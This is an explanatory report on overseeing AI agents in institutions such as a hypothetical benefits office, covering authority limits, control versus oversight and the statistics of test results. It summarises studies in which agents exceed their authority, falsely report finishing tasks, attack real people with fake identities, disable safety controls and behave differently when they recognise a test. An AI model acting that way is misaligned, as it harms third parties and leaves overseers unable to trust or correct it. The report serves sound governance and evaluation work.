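# AI Systems inside Institutions: Oversight When Behaviour Is Not Fully Planned

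## What changes when an AI system joins a working institution

Tax agencies, hospitals, schools and companies have begun to give AI systems some of their daily work. Many of these systems are AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as sending messages, changing records or running code. An embedded system is an agent that has a continuing role in an institution's work and access to its records, tools or people. Overseeing one takes some engineering and a good deal of ordinary administration, because it works among staff who have their own ways of doing things and will sometimes behave in ways that nobody designed or tested for.

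For five months, an AI agent took part in the group chats of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It had its own account, and a team could give it the same access as a human colleague. When people in a chat discussed a software fault, the agent could use their messages to file a bug report without being asked. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. They found that the agent had a wide range of technical abilities but struggled with the unwritten conventions of teamwork, and disrupted work as a result. The interviews show what these problems looked like, but not how often they occurred.

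Everyone on those teams had signed a consent form, but people outside an institution seldom get that choice. Bracken (2026) reports in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* that the IRS, the US tax agency, is piloting an agent for possible fraud cases. After other software flags a suspicious return, the agent is supposed to read and summarise the taxpayer's reply, build a case and hand it to an employee, who decides. A taxpayer could be affected if the agent's summary leaves out part of their explanation, perhaps without knowing that there is an agent.

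When an AI system joins an institution, it works alongside people under the same written rules and on the same records, and its actions, like theirs, affect third parties. It may or may not pick up the unwritten rules. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the political economist Elinor Ostrom's term "rules in use" for the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job and that may not be written down. In the paper's hospital example, a senior doctor questions a junior one closely before accepting a recommendation, and the junior doctor's answers, including the hesitations, help the team catch mistakes.

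### A hypothetical benefits office

A hypothetical public office receives 5,000 applications for benefits a month. Its AI agent takes 20 actions on each, such as opening documents, checking them against records, drafting letters and updating the file, for a total of 100,000 actions a month. Of these, 1,000 are hard to undo, meaning nobody can reverse their effects fully, quickly or cheaply. For example, if a letter wrongly refuses a claim, the office can send a second letter, but by then the applicant may have borrowed money or given up a flat.

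The office is imaginary but plausible. In May, the nonprofit Code for America (2026) announced that it was designing and piloting tools, based on Anthropic's model Claude, for the caseworkers who administer food benefits in the United States. The assumed 1% share of hard-to-undo actions also has some evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), of which 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But Claude itself classified the calls, and nearly half of them were for software engineering. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so the share in a benefits office might well be higher.

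### Who acts for whom, and with what authority

The EU's AI Act defines the provider as the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority in its work (European Commission, *Article 3*). In the example, a software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

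The office is also the principal, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from the law of agency, where one person agrees to act for another and under that other's control. An AI system can't legally agree to anything, so the fit is imperfect, but the legal idea does make clear that the agent acts for the office, even though it writes to applicants all day and may be very helpful to them.

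Authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, and it can be much narrower than what the agent is technically able to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of an agent that can delete the files in a workspace but doesn't thereby have permission to delete them. Conventional software mostly closes this gap with access rules that permit or block an operation. But agents receive much of their authority in ordinary language, which leaves some of its limits unclear. The same gap appears when AI agents fill every post. In the firm of agents that *MiniCorp* (2026) describes, the quality engineer could detect and diagnose a defect but had no authority to hold back the batch. The supply chain agent had that authority, so the two dealt with each other directly and bypassed the chief executive.

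An institution that adopts an AI system takes on a configuration, which includes the model and its instructions, tools, permissions and points of human involvement. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 286 tasks on 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software, and the share of runs in which the agent exceeded its authority ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. The lowest and highest rates came from the same surrounding software with different models, so when a provider swaps the model, the deployer has, in practice, a new system to assess. Changing the instructions or removing an approval step also changes the configuration, even if the product keeps its name.

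### Oversight and control

People use "control" and "oversight" loosely, and regulations are not much more precise. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them by timing and level. Control acts on the operation itself, before or while it runs, to prevent a failure. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them or give someone a reason to avoid the next one. In the benefits office, software that blocks any payment above a set sum is control, while an audit of last month's closed cases is oversight.

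The line between control and oversight can blur. An officer who reads every refusal letter before it goes out is part of a control under this scheme, though most people would call the job oversight. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge this with the example of an automated factory line and a human quality inspector. A manager can describe these as two systems, one overseeing the other, or as a single system with a person inside it. The authors care less about the label than about whether the institution can state which risk the arrangement addresses and how it might fail.

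It is still worth distinguishing control from oversight, because they depend on different things. Control needs either a known system with defined limits or a person who can judge on the spot. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing controls that limit failures becomes impossible if the context changes or the scope of action is open. That seems too strong for a benefits office, where a cap on payments holds whatever else the agent does, although the cap protects only against excessive payments. Oversight can deal with an unforeseen failure if someone notices it in time to repair the damage.

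*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader definition of human oversight, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Several people or departments often share the work. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. This definition is close to ordinary usage, and it includes stopping a bad letter before it is sent.

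"Deliberate" in that definition means that somebody has to be assigned to oversight and trained for it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor how that work is going. A caseworker who decides a claim with the help of the agent's summary is doing the task. A supervisor who compares a sample of summaries with the original documents is doing oversight. One person can do both, but the IRS official's assurance that judgements will stay with a human covers only who decides the case, and somebody also has to check the agent.

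### Planned and unplanned behaviour

Behaviour is planned if somebody specified it in the design, instructed the system to do it or observed it in a test. Everything else is unplanned. A planned behaviour can be a fault that testers found and the office accepted, and an unplanned one can be a helpful habit that first appears in the third month. Planned behaviour can still surprise the office if the provider saw it in testing and never mentioned it, but the remedy then is better disclosure. EU law makes a similar distinction for changes to a system. Part of the European Commission's definition of a "substantial modification" is that the provider did not foresee or plan it in its initial assessment.

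Unplanned behaviour matters most in live use, where actions affect real people, records or money. It comes in three kinds, and each needs a different response.

Sometimes the agent acts outside its authority. Say the benefits office lets its agent write to applicants and to their employers. One applicant's rent looks doubtful, the landlord's address is in the file, and the agent emails the landlord to ask. The email tool accepts any address, so nothing stops the message, and the landlord now knows that the tenant has applied for benefits. Harm is not essential to this kind of behaviour. Zhang and colleagues open with a woman who asks her agent to recommend emails for archiving or deletion, and finds that it has already archived and deleted some. She loses nothing of importance, and an evaluation that looked only for damage would have passed the agent. Across their 6,864 test runs, agents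 exceeded their authority in 19.2%. They built the tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping, so nobody should expect that rate in routine office work, but it does show that the problem is not confined to one weak product. (A provider that has seen such behaviour in its own tests can no longer call it unplanned. It remains unauthorised.)

An agent can also do something unforeseen that is within its authority. The office allows its agent to add notes to case files. In the second month, without being asked, the agent begins adding notes to dozens of incomplete applications, pointing out that the paper form still asks for a certificate the office stopped issuing in January. Staff correct the form, and the number of incomplete applications falls. An office that treated every departure from the plan as a malfunction would have stopped these useful notes. But the agent could as easily have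 written notes that prejudice the next reader against an applicant, so someone has to read the notes and decide whether they are acceptable.

The third possibility is a result that arises only from the combination of system, staff and procedures. The agent places complete applications at the top of the queue, as instructed. Caseworkers start at the top, as they always have. A long-standing rule closes any application that has waited 60 days. People with complicated lives rarely have complete papers, so their applications stay at the bottom of the queue until the rule closes them, although no one has refused them. An inspector could check each of the agent's actions and find nothing wrong.

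Engineers who study accidents have long treated safety as an emergent property of technology, people and institutions together. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies this view to AI and argues that perfecting the model alone cannot make a system safe. One of his cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and many of them lost their homes or fell deep into debt. The algorithms themselves discriminated by ethnicity and income, but Dobbe also points to institutional failures, including the lack of a proper way for families to contest the decisions.

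### Why a list of approved behaviours no longer suffices

Institutions have traditionally authorised office software by listing its functions, testing each one and signing the list. This works when the list is complete, but an agent's list can't be, because an agent is useful for choosing its own steps. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that a person gives an agent an end goal and some constraints and leaves it to work out the means, which the person might find difficult or impossible to specify in advance. A driverless taxi, for example, is useful because the passenger doesn't have to dictate every turn.

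An office can and should approve kinds of action instead, such as "open a document" or "send a letter", but approving each step doesn't amount to approving the sequence. Reading a medical report and writing to an employer to confirm wages are both approved, but if the agent does one after the other, the diagnosis may end up in the letter. Even if the agent had only ten kinds of action available at each of its 20 steps, there would be 10²⁰ possible sequences, far more than the 60,000 applications the office handles a year. Nearly all of those sequences are nonsense that no agent would produce, but nobody could read through the rest beforehand. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that fetches outside data, writes a script to process it and passes the result to another agent for a summary. The paper argues that nobody could have specified the implications of such a path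 at design time. Testing reduces the uncertainty, but how much depends on how closely the tests resemble live use.

Offices have never had a complete list for their human staff either, and they managed. Much of what they learned carries over to AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names minimal permissions for each role, separate people to initiate and approve consequential actions, and records that an auditor can follow. Other methods don't carry over, because agents work faster than people can intervene and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter them. Copies of an agent also share its flaws. If ten caseworkers divided the 5,000 monthly applications equally, one caseworker's bad habit would affect 500 of them, and a colleague might notice the difference. The same habit in the agent could affect all 5,000, and there would be no colleague's work to compare them with.

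Having a person approve every action in the benefits office would mean 100,000 approvals a month. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" with current government staffing. He would give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop. Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an interest in this debate, holds that overseers need not approve every action so long as they can intervene when it matters.

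Reviewing actions after the agent takes them is probably right for 99,000 of the office's monthly actions, since someone who finds a mistake can still correct it with reasonable effort. Later review helps much less with the other 1,000, where someone or something has to step in before the agent acts.

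## Judging what tests say about live use

Before the benefits office lets its agent work on real applications, the director will receive a test report. Suppose the provider ran 3,000 trials and the agent never failed. That is real evidence, but it rules out less than most readers would guess, and even less if the trials differed from the work the agent will do.

### What a clean record can rule out

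Let p be the probability that the agent fails in any one trial. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p and, if the trials are independent, through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the director can ask how high p could be before a clean record became less than a one-in-20 event. That value is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

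(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If each trial was a single action, an agent that takes 100,000 actions a month could fail up to 100 times in that month and still be consistent with its clean test results.

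The figure of 100 failures a month is an upper bound, and the true number may be two or zero. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. The provider would need 300,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a month. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise it to about 4.7/n, or 158 failures a month. If the provider then repaired the fault and reran the same 3,000 trials, a clean result would be weaker evidence than it appears, because the repair was made to fit those trials.

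The director should also find out what the provider counted as a trial. If it was a whole application with its 20 actions, 3,000 clean trials imply that at most about five of the office's 5,000 monthly applications would fail. If it was a single action, the test covered the work of only 150 applications.

Hard-to-undo actions need their own calculation. They make up 1% of what the agent does, so a test with the same mix would include only about 30 of them. Thirty trials without a mistake give an upper bound of 10% on the error rate. For the office's 1,000 hard-to-undo actions a month, that means up to 100 mistakes that nobody can fully reverse. A provider can get a tighter bound by testing these actions far more often than they occur in practice.

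All of this assumes independent trials. Suppose the provider ran 100 case files 30 times each. If the file alone determines whether the agent fails, the 3,000 runs contain only 100 independent trials, the bound rises to 3%, and the ceiling is 3,000 failures a month. The effective number of independent trials is usually somewhere between 100 and 3,000. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for repeated measurements, which divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per file and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same file. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as about 194 independent trials, and the ceiling is roughly 1,550 failures a month. A clean record has no failures from which to estimate ρ, so someone has to assume a value.

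The rule also assumes that the trials come from the same situations as live use. If 1% of the office's actions concern something the test never included, such as applicants with a court-appointed guardian, the test puts no limit on the failure rate for those actions. If the agent got them all wrong, the office would have another 1,000 failures a month. Running 300,000 trials of the same kind as before would cut the original 100 to one but would not reduce the 1,000.

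### Why live use differs from a test

Nobody can list every situation a test has missed, but some differences between tests and offices are predictable.

An agent can produce different outputs for the same input. If it mishandles a certain file one time in 20, a single test run on that file will show no error 95% of the time, and five runs will all show no error 77% of the time. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, cite τ-bench, a set of service tasks where systems that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable when they had to complete it on every repeat. They also caution against a popular measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that an AI system completes with 50% success. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may be very capable, but a benefits office couldn't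 use a system that got half of its cases wrong.

Most tests are also short. The office's agent will run for months, and if it keeps notes, a mistake in the second week can affect its work in the tenth. Zhu and Cai cite evidence that groups of agents debating a problem can drift away from it over longer exchanges. A report on thousands of brief trials, each starting with an empty memory, provides little evidence about problems that develop over time.

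And a test usually has one cooperative user, while an office has colleagues in a hurry, applicants in distress and the occasional fraudster.

### Agents among people who want things from them

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment closer to office conditions. The experiment used six agents, each with a lasting memory, an email account, access to a shared chat server and broad control of its own virtual computer. Each agent's owner had configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to break them. The paper presents eleven case studies, the last of them from after the two weeks.

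The agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. They carried out most requests that weren't obviously harmful, including ones that did nothing for the owner. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and later the contents of nine emails between other people. In a benefits office, nearly everyone who writes to the agent is also not its owner: applicants, landlords, employers, perhaps an applicant's former partner. A test in which only caseworkers give instructions can't detect this failure.

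Bad practice also spread between agents. One agent adopted a set of rules that an outsider controlled. Following them, it removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also passed the rules to another agent without being asked. Caution could spread too. After two agents received the same suspicious request, the one that had refused warned the one that had complied, and they agreed on a stricter policy. For an office with several agents, this undermines the assumption that failures are independent in live use too. A ceiling of 100 failures a month averages three or four a day, but failures that spread between agents could all happen on the same day.

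Agents also reported finishing work that they hadn't finished. After promising to delete a confidential email, one agent reset its own email program and announced that the secret was gone. The email was still in the owner's online mailbox, and the owner had to set up the agent's email again. The same agent later announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but kept responding. A test that graded agents by their closing messages would have counted the deletion as a success, so the director should check that the testers looked at the mailbox or the case file itself. The same problem arises in live use, where a caseworker who reads that the agent has corrected an address will probably not open the record to check.

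These results don't give a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, and one example is enough for that. They describe five cases in which the agents resisted an attempted manipulation, but they didn't document every unsuccessful manipulation, so the total number of attempts is unknown. The software was also immature and often broke down, and the agents had far more freedom than a sensible office would allow. The office can use the study to decide what to test for.

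### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran an exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations with no part in the exercise. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

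Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of 35 runs using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 44 runs, shared among five models, had none, but that is weak evidence in those models' favour. Even if all 44 runs had used one model, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of nearly 7%.

The 21% isn't an estimate of the rate in any actual office. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and argued that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incident (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). She is right about the set-up, but nobody asked the agents to deceive a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that similar behaviour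 has appeared at several developers, which suggests that it is hard to train away.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI identified this as one cause of the overstepping, and thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. It can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. Ordinary offices often produce near-impossible tasks. For example, a caseworker might tell an agent to close a file by Friday when the employer who has to confirm the applicant's wages has gone out of business. A test with only solvable cases will not show what the agent does in such a case.

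During the exercise, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had recognised them as real. They replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet access. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and let the agent continue. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

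With about four additions of accurate information about real people, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When a section explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models say and do depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models. Still, the result should discourage an office from testing its agent by interview. If the director asks the agent whether it would ever write to an applicant's landlord, the reply is evidence about how the agent answers questions, which may differ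 from how it acts.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favours reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but this remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training process. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid reasons, and every invalid reason they found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. All their scenarios were cybersecurity exercises, so it is not known whether an agent that handles benefit claims would reason in the same way. AISI (2026) argues that the question matters outside testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

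### Models that recognise a test

A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may behave worse than it would in live use, because nothing seems to be at stake. If it suspects that someone is testing whether it respects its limits, it may behave better. Test results can therefore be wrong in either direction.

For the newest measurements, from the same investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, several times each, and counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also looked at the reasons models gave in their written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

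| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
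| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither of the two zeros at the bottom can be taken at face value. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because something blocked it, and a more capable model might have found a way round. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

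Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason, but it may have known that it was being watched. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended and keeps to its limits. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The later Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never, showed much higher awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct rather than better recognition of tests. The 300 runs without an attack were also 100 scenarios run three times each, so the upper bound on the attack rate could be as high as 3%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give.

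GPT-6 Astra's 32% could instead be too high, because the model might have behaved better on a real network. In 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a recognised simulation as important evidence, because models also mistake real situations for simulations. They cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this kind of reasoning appeared in the company's internal live use. If the same share applied to the benefits office, the agent would treat 38 applications a month as simulated.

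Testers sometimes mislead the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A first scan picked out only 9.2 million of these for closer review, and in most of the others the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar, so four in 481 million would understate how often it fails when it has the opportunity. A test report should give the number of runs in which the failure was possible, how often the model recognised the test, and whether the results differed when it did.

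### Testing the configuration

AISI tested its models with safeguards off, but the benefits office will presumably leave them on, and this difference can matter a great deal. In August 2026, OpenAI published a report on an incident in which agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* quotes OpenAI as reporting that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product.

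The word "could" makes this closer to a best case than an average, and the ratio means little without the underlying rates. A fall from 10% to 0.1% would still leave 100 failures in the office's 100,000 monthly actions, while a fall from 0.1% to 0.001% would leave one. The finding is good news for people who use ChatGPT as OpenAI supplies it, but an office that connects the same model to its own case files and gives it its own instructions can't assume that it will get the lower rate.

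Zhu and Cai treat any test result as describing a system with four parts: the model, the software that manages its context and actions, the environment it acts in, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing one part can change the result even if the model stays the same. They cite research in which redesigning a coding agent's commands and feedback materially changed its performance. The differences that Zhang and colleagues found between configurations are consistent with this.

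The test report therefore has to identify the exact configuration, including which safeguards were on. If that configuration differs from the one the office is about to install, the office needs to run its own trials. It could run the agent on 300 closed applications, using a copy of its records and an email system that delivers nothing. If there are no failures in those 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, or 50 applications a month, which is ten times the bound from 3,000 whole applications. I still expect the office's trials to be more informative than the provider's 3,000 if the provider used different instructions and tools.

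The office can include cases that a provider's test is likely to lack, such as requests from people with no right to the information and files that nobody could complete by the deadline.

These results go out of date, so the office should rerun its trials whenever the configuration changes. AISI once judged open internet access an acceptable risk in its exercises, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Even repeated trials on closed files can't show how applicants would react to what the agent does. To learn that, the office needs a field trial with real applicants, and it has to decide what the agent may do before the trial starts.

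## Setting what the system may do

Before the field trial starts, the benefits office has to write down its agent's task, the data and tools the agent may use, who may instruct it, what it must ask about and what it must never do. The office can express some of these limits only as written instructions, and has to rely on the agent to interpret them. It can build others into the software, so that a forbidden action fails even if the agent decides to take it. The choice between the two kinds of limit matters most for the 1,000 monthly actions that are hard to undo.

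### Writing the authority down

"Process benefit applications" is a poor task description because it has no stopping point. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which the agent was supposed to find in its own workspace. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and kept going until it ran out of steps. A better description for the office would be "Check each application against the list of required documents, request whatever is missing, write a summary for the assigned caseworker, then stop."

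The task determines which data and tools the agent needs. It needs the application, the documents that came with it and the wage register, but not the files of the applicant's relatives, even if those files are in the same database. It has reason to write to applicants and occasionally to employers, but not to landlords.

Next, the office decides who may give instructions. The caseworker assigned to a file can instruct the agent about that file, and the director can change the agent's standing instructions. Anyone else who writes to the agent only supplies information. If an applicant writes that the caseworker has already agreed to an exception, the agent should check that claim. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied would often have acted on it without checking.

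Instructions also need an order of precedence and an end date. Suppose a manager tells the agent in March to skip the address check while a database is down. If nobody withdraws the instruction, the agent may still be skipping the check in June. The 14 sources of pressure that Zhang and colleagues test include expired instructions like this one and standing settings that conflict with a new request.

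For actions that need permission, the office has to name the person who answers requests and decide what happens if nobody answers. If the caseworker is on holiday, for example, the letter has to wait. The list of forbidden actions can be short, but the agent also needs a permitted action for when it gets stuck, such as returning the file to a caseworker with an explanation. Otherwise, a file that nobody can complete becomes a near-impossible task, and AISI suspects that such tasks push models towards breaking rules.

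### Limits in words and limits in software

An instruction works only if the model takes it into account and interprets it as the office intended. A permission doesn't depend on this, because software outside the model enforces it. If the email program accepts only the applicant's registered address and the addresses of employers in the wage register, a message to the landlord fails even if there is a good reason to send it.

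Software can enforce rules about things it can recognise, such as an address, a sum of money or a file number, but it can't enforce a rule that a summary must be fair to the applicant. It can also prevent some harmful combinations of permitted actions. For example, the office could block the agent from writing to an employer about any case in which it has opened a medical report. Caseworkers would then have to write those letters themselves, which seems reasonable if there are few of them.

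Everything else depends on written rules, and models follow clear ones well in tests. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave three models written policies and cases in which the right decision followed from the policy. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages their success on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. In all six errors, the model asked when it should have acted. In 204 attempts at 17 decisions adapted from retail tasks, the same models never tried an unauthorised action. Even if those attempts were independent, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, or 15 of the office's 1,000 hard-to-undo actions a month.

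Reports from users are less encouraging. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find accounts of agents departing from their users' expectations. Of the 6,623 failures it found, 13.0% involved an agent ignoring an explicit instruction. These reports are compatible with the test results, because people rarely post about instructions an agent followed, and real tasks are longer and messier than test cases. The share of reports in which agents didn't follow instructions or agreed plans fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026.

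An instruction can have a large effect and still be insufficient. In three of 25 replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 attacked despite an explicit instruction not to. A 12% failure rate is far too high for an action that nobody can reverse.

An agent may find a way round its permissions. In 88 of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent bypassed or disabled a safety or security control to continue its task. The office therefore has to keep the settings that limit the agent where the agent can't change them.

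### How often agents overstep when nothing blocks them

AuthorizationBench, the test that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how well limits in words hold on their own. Each task has an authorisation contract, written

A = (I, C, O)

where I is the user's instruction, C is a set of completion criteria and O is a set of actions outside the agent's authority. The agent completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in C. It acts out of authorisation if it takes at least one action in O, whether or not any harm follows. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. It has completed the task and exceeded its authority.

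The agent receives the instruction but not the list of forbidden actions. It can always complete the task without taking a forbidden action, and it can contact a simulated user who answers questions and refuses any request to take one. No technical barrier prevents the forbidden actions. A language model reviewed the runs afterwards and agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 authorisation judgements.

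The 24 configurations combined four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three sets of surrounding software. The overall rate was 19.2%, and 19.1% when Zhang and colleagues counted only the runs in which agents completed the task. An office that checks only whether the work is finished will therefore learn very little about whether the agent stayed within its authority.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But two of the models changed in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. An office that pays for a higher effort setting can't assume that compliance will improve.

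In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. The researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks in which one version contained a malicious instruction planted by a third party and the other contained a harmless pressure, such as a vague request, an urgent-looking item next to the assigned one, or a forbidden shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under harmless pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions. In another 91 pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority. If the benefits office checked only for hostile emails in a security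 review, it would miss the risk from vague requests by busy caseworkers, such as "sort this one out".

The 19.2% rate does not imply 960 oversteps among the office's 5,000 monthly applications. Every task was based on known cases of overstepping and includes some pressure to overstep. The testers also left the forbidden route open, whereas a sensible office would have blocked many such routes. On the other hand, the judge counted only the actions listed in each contract, so it could have missed other oversteps, and no run was meant to last more than five minutes. The rate in an actual office could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the benchmark.

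Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask. A task with an obvious boundary might both prompt a question and be easy to do properly. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, surrounding software, reasoning effort and subject area, but these adjustments don't remove differences between individual tasks. The association was also much weaker for Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort, which consulted the user in 40% of its runs and overstepped in 15.3% of those runs and 16.8% of the others. To find out whether asking prevents overstepping, researchers would have to make agents ask in a random half of the runs.

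Agents asked the user something in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of these (68.4%) every question came after the first unauthorised action. To know whether its agent asks permission, the office therefore has to compare the time of each question with the time of the action.

### Whether an agent will ask

If the office tells its agent to ask whenever an action seems serious, the agent has to judge what is serious, and DelegationBench gives several reasons not to rely on that judgement.

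Pochampally wrote 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. Ten models chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Separating requests for permission from requests for facts is useful because "May I write to the employer?" and "Which of the applicant's two employers do you mean?" need different kinds of answers. In one pair of scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent can move a file to the trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

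Pochampally put the same 48 decisions to the models in five equivalent formats, including a menu, the same menu in a different order and an open question. Changing the format shifted how often a model chose to act by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by as much as 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. An office that rewrites its instructions to make them clearer may therefore change how often its agent asks instead of acting, and it should repeat its trials after even a modest rewording.

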